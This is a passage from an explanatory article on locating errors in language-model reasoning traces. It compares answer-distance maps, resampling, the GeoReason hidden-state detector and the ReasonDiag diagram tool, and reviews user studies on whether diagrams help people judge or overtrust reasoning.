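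Most wrong traces, then, contain no turn away from the correct answer. The map may still show when a wrong option becomes the nearest and stays nearest, but the mistake could be much earlier. Suppose a model misreads the 60% at step 2 and calculates correctly from then on. Its distances to the answers may hardly change until a wrong total appears at step 9, and someone who reads only that step will find no error in the arithmetic.

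### From an unusual path to a cause

The appliance trace suggests a way to investigate other failures. The first step is to choose which traces to read, using a rule fixed in advance. One possible rule selects every trace in which some option's distance falls below 0.1 and the model then gives a different answer. This rule can be applied without an answer key. It would select the appliance trace, along with traces in which the model dropped a wrong answer for the right one, which are useful for comparison.

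The answer-distance verifier can also rank whole traces, although it doesn't show which step went wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest using it to drop weak branches during a tree search, but they don't test this. Whichever rule is used, it also helps to read a few ordinary traces of the same question. Otherwise, any odd sentence in the failed trace may look like the cause.

The next task is to find the step where the path changes. The safest way is to plot the distance to every option against the step number, because a jump on a t-SNE map may come from the projection. A large change is not necessarily a mistake, as the model may be correcting an earlier error. In maps of the reasoning model QwQ-32B, Zhou and colleagues saw more self-checking and self-correction in correct traces than in incorrect ones.

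The reader then reads the text at that step and traces its numbers and assumptions back to the sentences that supplied them. It is then worth writing down a suspected cause that further tests could disprove, such as "the model matched 28% to the wrong letter".

Resampling can show whether the failure was bad luck. In the appliance trace, the researcher would cut the text after step 12 and let the model finish 100 times, which takes little compute because only one short sentence remains. If 96 runs choose B and four choose C, the original answer was bad luck, and taking a vote among several runs would remove most errors of this kind. If 70 runs choose C, something in the question or the earlier steps is making the model favour it.

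To confirm the cause of an error, the researcher changes only the suspected cause. Here, the researcher could remove the letters and ask for the percentage itself. If the model then answers 28% nearly every time, the calculation wasn't the problem. The researcher could also reorder the options so that 28% is D, provided the earlier steps don't mention any letters. If the model still answers C, it may have a habit of choosing that letter. If it answers E, it may be miscounting the options.

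Even a confirmed cause explains the error in only one trace. To show that the model often confuses letters, the researcher would have to repeat the test on many other questions.

### Finding the first wrong step from hidden states

A person has to carry out this procedure for every trace. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) try to find the first wrong step automatically with a method called GeoReason. They represent each step as one vector by averaging the last-layer hidden states of all its tokens. They expect these vectors to follow a fairly regular path while the reasoning is correct, and the first error to appear as an unusual movement.

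GeoReason has two versions, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives labels saying which steps are right, even for the traces used to test it. It moves each trace so that the average of its correct steps lies at zero, and divides by their spread. It then looks for directions in which first errors stand out from correct steps. These are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

$$M = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^{\top} + C_1 - \alpha C_0$$

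Here *μ*<sub>0</sub> and *C*<sub>0</sub> are the mean and covariance of the correct steps, and *μ*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>1</sub> are those of the first errors, with later wrong steps included at a quarter of the weight. The number *α*, set to 1, controls how strongly the method avoids directions in which correct steps vary a lot. Ordinary PCA would keep these directions, although they may reflect only topic or wording.

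The teacher keeps 16 directions. In this smaller space, it measures where each step lies, how far the state has just moved, how much that movement differs from the previous one, and whether the direction has changed. A small neural network turns these measurements into a probability that the step is wrong.

A new trace has no labels, so the student uses only the hidden states. It is a neural network that processes the whole trace and is trained to match both the human labels and the teacher's probabilities. The first step whose probability passes a threshold is the predicted first error.

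Alvarez and Baheri tested both versions on two sets of mathematical solutions (ProcessBench and PRM800K), a set of generated hallucinations (HaluEval) and a set of factual questions (TruthfulQA). For comparison, they also used token entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token and needs no training beyond the choice of a threshold. These are the accuracies for locating the first error:

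| Dataset | Teacher | Student | Student trained only on the other three datasets | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 68.7% | 34.4% | 38.7% | 46.3% |
| PRM800K | 88.4% | 92.9% | 9.7% | 43.8% |
| HaluEval | 68.7% | 78.6% | 59.8% | 42.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 93.2% | 96.8% | 50.4% | 68.5% |

On ProcessBench, the student is 12 points behind token entropy even when the training and test data come from the same datasets, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that both versions beat the simpler methods in that setting. On datasets left out of its training, the student does worse than token entropy in three cases out of four. Its fall from 92.9% to 9.7% on PRM800K suggests that it had learned something specific to that dataset.

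Changing the language model causes a similar drop. When Alvarez and Baheri trained and tested the student on the same model (Qwen, Llama or Mistral), it located 74% to 76% of first errors. On either of the other two models, it located 27% to 35%, and its AUC for telling wrong steps from right ones was between 0.33 and 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Anyone using the student would therefore need labelled traces from their own model, and probably from their own kind of question.

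### What the labels give away

The teacher's results are much more stable, with an AUC between 0.90 and 0.92 whichever of the three models supplies the training and test traces. Alvarez and Baheri conclude that errors leave a general geometric signal, which the student fails to learn. But part of the teacher's success may come directly from the labels.

The teacher measures every step from the average of the correct steps. Each correct step helps to determine that average and pulls it a little closer, while a wrong step does not. If the hidden states were random and had nothing to do with errors, the average squared distances from the centre for a trace with *n* correct steps would be proportional to

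$$1 - \frac{1}{n} \;\text{ for correct steps}, \qquad 1 + \frac{1}{n} \;\text{ for wrong steps}$$

With four correct steps, these are 0.75 and 1.25. If the steps varied equally in 16 independent directions, ranking them by distance from the centre would give an AUC of about 0.84. With ten correct steps, the AUC would be about 0.65. With only one, the correct step would lie exactly at the centre and every wrong step would be farther away.

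This advantage would appear with any model and any dataset, so the teacher's stability is weak evidence of a general signal. Alvarez and Baheri say the teacher can't serve as a practical detector and call it an upper bound on what the hidden states contain, but that bound could be far too high. Running the teacher on random vectors with the same step labels would show how much of its score comes from this advantage.

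Their scoring also counts every step after the first error as wrong, so late steps are labelled wrong more often than early ones. A program that used only the step number would therefore score above chance on AUC. The accuracies in the table are a fairer test because the program has to find one particular step.

Alvarez and Baheri also map the teacher's space. In this map, 83.9% of first errors lie more than one standard deviation from the correct steps, compared with 41.1% of later wrong steps. They take this to mean that the hidden states leave the normal region at the first error and then partly return. They don't say how many correct steps lie outside the boundary. In a two-dimensional bell-shaped cloud, about 61% of points fall outside the one-standard-deviation ellipse. If their boundary is such an ellipse, later wrong steps are closer to the centre than correct ones.

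The paper also proves that the method will probably find the first error if that error causes a movement clearly larger than the normal variation. The proof guarantees nothing when an error leaves the hidden states looking normal, as Alvarez and Baheri point out. It also shows that long traces are harder, because each correct step before the error is another chance for a false alarm. If each of these steps has an independent 2% chance of causing one, the method avoids a false alarm 92% of the time when the first error is at step 5, but only 37% of the time when it is at step 50.

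### Following the red lines

Another approach is to mark suspected errors on a diagram and let a person judge them. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues built ReasonDiag to do this (*When the Chain Breaks*, 2026). They say that earlier graph interfaces, such as iGraph, leave users to find the errors by reading the original trace.

ReasonDiag cuts a trace into sentences and asks a language model which earlier sentences each one depends on. It checks factual claims against web sources, and flags a claim if the sources conflict or it can't find any. For logical steps, a language model translates the sentences into formal statements, and the program Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows from them. Even a small unstated assumption can get a step flagged. The user sees each sentence as a circle, with red lines from suspected errors to the later sentences that depend on them.

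To test the flags, Chen and colleagues had people label 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 traces. On average, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors in a trace, but only 31% of its flags were correct. A simpler method, asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct.

Chen and colleagues prefer to find more errors even if that means more false alarms, since a missed error may force the user to search the whole trace. Suppose 10 of 100 sentences are wrong. At its average rates, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 sentences, eight of them correctly, and miss two errors. Checking the flagged sentences is less work than checking all 100, but the rates vary widely between traces. In one of the 13 traces, only 5% of the flags were correct.

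About 44% of the false alarms occurred because the tool wrongly flagged an early step and then flagged later steps that depended on it. Checking the earliest flag first therefore makes sense, since dismissing it may clear several others.

A mathematics student who tried ReasonDiag used it to examine a 97-step trace about the digits of a number. She started from the final answer and followed the red line back to a subtraction in which the model had to borrow one from the thousands but never reduced the thousands digit.

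The other, a PhD student in machine learning, examined a DeepSeek-R1 trace about baseball statistics from 1977. The model first recalled some figures with phrases such as "but I'm not sure", then treated them as established without finding new evidence. He also noticed that the model had collected facts about another player, Roy White, but dropped him without making the necessary comparison.

In both cases, as with the appliance, the picture showed where to look, and the reason for the failure was in the text. Another participant said finding the root cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning". Chen and colleagues also found that users could locate a suspicious step more easily than they could explain what was wrong with it, especially when the error was logical. For factual errors, the tool could show them the evidence against the claim.

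ReasonDiag can check only the reasoning that a model's vendor provides. Chen and colleagues report that in March 2026 OpenAI and Google returned only summaries of their models' reasoning. ReasonDiag can work on a summary if it is detailed enough, but it can't find a mistake that the summary leaves out.

### What people prefer and what they get right

Sixteen people used ReasonDiag in sessions of about 50 minutes. After a guided tour, they had to judge whether the reasoning in two traces was correct, find the errors and explain them. They rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging correctness. Its lowest design rating, 5.44, was for how clearly the overview showed errors spreading. Some participants found the lines too dense to follow.

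These ratings are encouraging, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many errors the participants found or how long they took. The study also had no comparison group that read plain text, so it can't support their claim that the tool works better than reading text alone.

Felder and colleagues did make that comparison in the study of 18 people described in the first section. Seventeen preferred a picture to the plain text, with eleven choosing the nested blocks and six the timeline. The median usefulness rating was 8 out of 10 for the pictures and 4 for the text, but participants' answers improved much less consistently.

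Participants found the timeline the easiest to use, giving it a median rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 4 for plain text. But when asked to find the step at which the model became confident, 8 of the 18 got it right with the timeline, compared with 11 using plain text and 13 using the blocks. These differences are small, and some of the wrong answers were reasonable. Four people using the pictures chose an earlier step, and one explained that the model had already solved the problem by then.

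The pictures helped most when participants estimated how much of the trace the model spent checking its work. The median error was 0.3 percentage points with either picture and 14.6 with plain text. But both pictures displayed the share of each phase, so participants could read off the answer. None of the nine questions asked them to find a wrong step.

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Hippo, a tool that lets people change a model's reasoning. Hippo turns the chain of thought into a tree while the model is still writing. Users can stop the model, edit or delete parts of the tree, and ask for new branches. Hippo also pauses and prompts users for more information about their situation when necessary.

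The 16 participants in a study reported significantly more control with Hippo than with a simpler interface that also allowed editing. They also said they understood the reasoning better, were more aware of its assumptions and felt more confident in their final decisions. Pang and colleagues designed Hippo for decisions that involve trade-offs, such as where to go on holiday. Such decisions have no single right answer, so the study can't show whether the extra confidence was justified.

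| Study | Participants | Task | Compared with | Accuracy | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 16 | Find and explain errors in two traces | Nothing | Not reported | 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors |
| Felder and colleagues | 18 | Answer nine questions about each of three traces | Plain text | 17 of 18 (blocks) and 16 of 18 (timeline) judged the model's answer correctly, against 17 with text | 17 of 18 preferred a picture |
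| Pang and colleagues | 16 | Make decisions with a model's help | A simpler editable interface | No single right answer | More control and confidence |

Only Felder and colleagues measured how well people judged an answer with and without a picture, and they found no improvement. None of the three studies shows that people find more errors with a diagram than with plain text. That may be because the studies were small, or because they weren't designed to measure it.

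### Whether a clear diagram makes a wrong answer more convincing

A tidy diagram could also make people trust an answer too much. Pang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that just being shown an explanation can make people trust an AI system more and rely on it too much. A diagram might have a stronger effect, since it can look as though someone has already checked the reasoning.

In the study by Felder and colleagues, the reasoning for each question was identical in all three formats, but the median rating for logical soundness was 5 out of 5 with the blocks and 4 with the timeline or plain text. They describe this as a slight improvement. If the difference is real, the layout made the same reasoning look sounder, which would be harmful when the reasoning is wrong.

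Other results from the same study don't suggest greater trust. Participants' median confidence in their judgement of the answer was 5 with both the blocks and plain text, and 4 with the timeline. In interviews, some said that seeing the model check itself repeatedly made them more doubtful, but most of the others said they trusted the answer more because they understood how the model had reached it.

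ReasonDiag carries a more specific risk because it colours steps green when they seem correct. It misses about 20% of errors on average, so some wrong steps will look as though they have passed a check. A reader might examine a green step less carefully than the same sentence in plain text, though Chen and colleagues didn't test for this.

A proper test would use traces with both right and wrong answers, including some with errors the diagram doesn't mark. Each participant would see some traces as diagrams and others as plain text, then accept or reject each answer, state their confidence and point to any wrong step. The most important result would be how often people accepted wrong answers in each format.

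Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If people accepted 20% of wrong answers with plain text and 30% with a diagram, detecting that difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 290 judgements of wrong answers in each format, and more if each person judged several. Felder and colleagues collected 18 judgements per format, counting right and wrong answers together.

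Designers can try to reduce the risk in the meantime. Pang and colleagues discuss "cognitive forcing", which means making people think about a problem before they rely on a system's advice. A tool like ReasonDiag could hide the red and green marks until the reader has chosen the step that looks most suspicious. It could also record whether readers changed their choice after seeing the marks, and whether the new choice was better.
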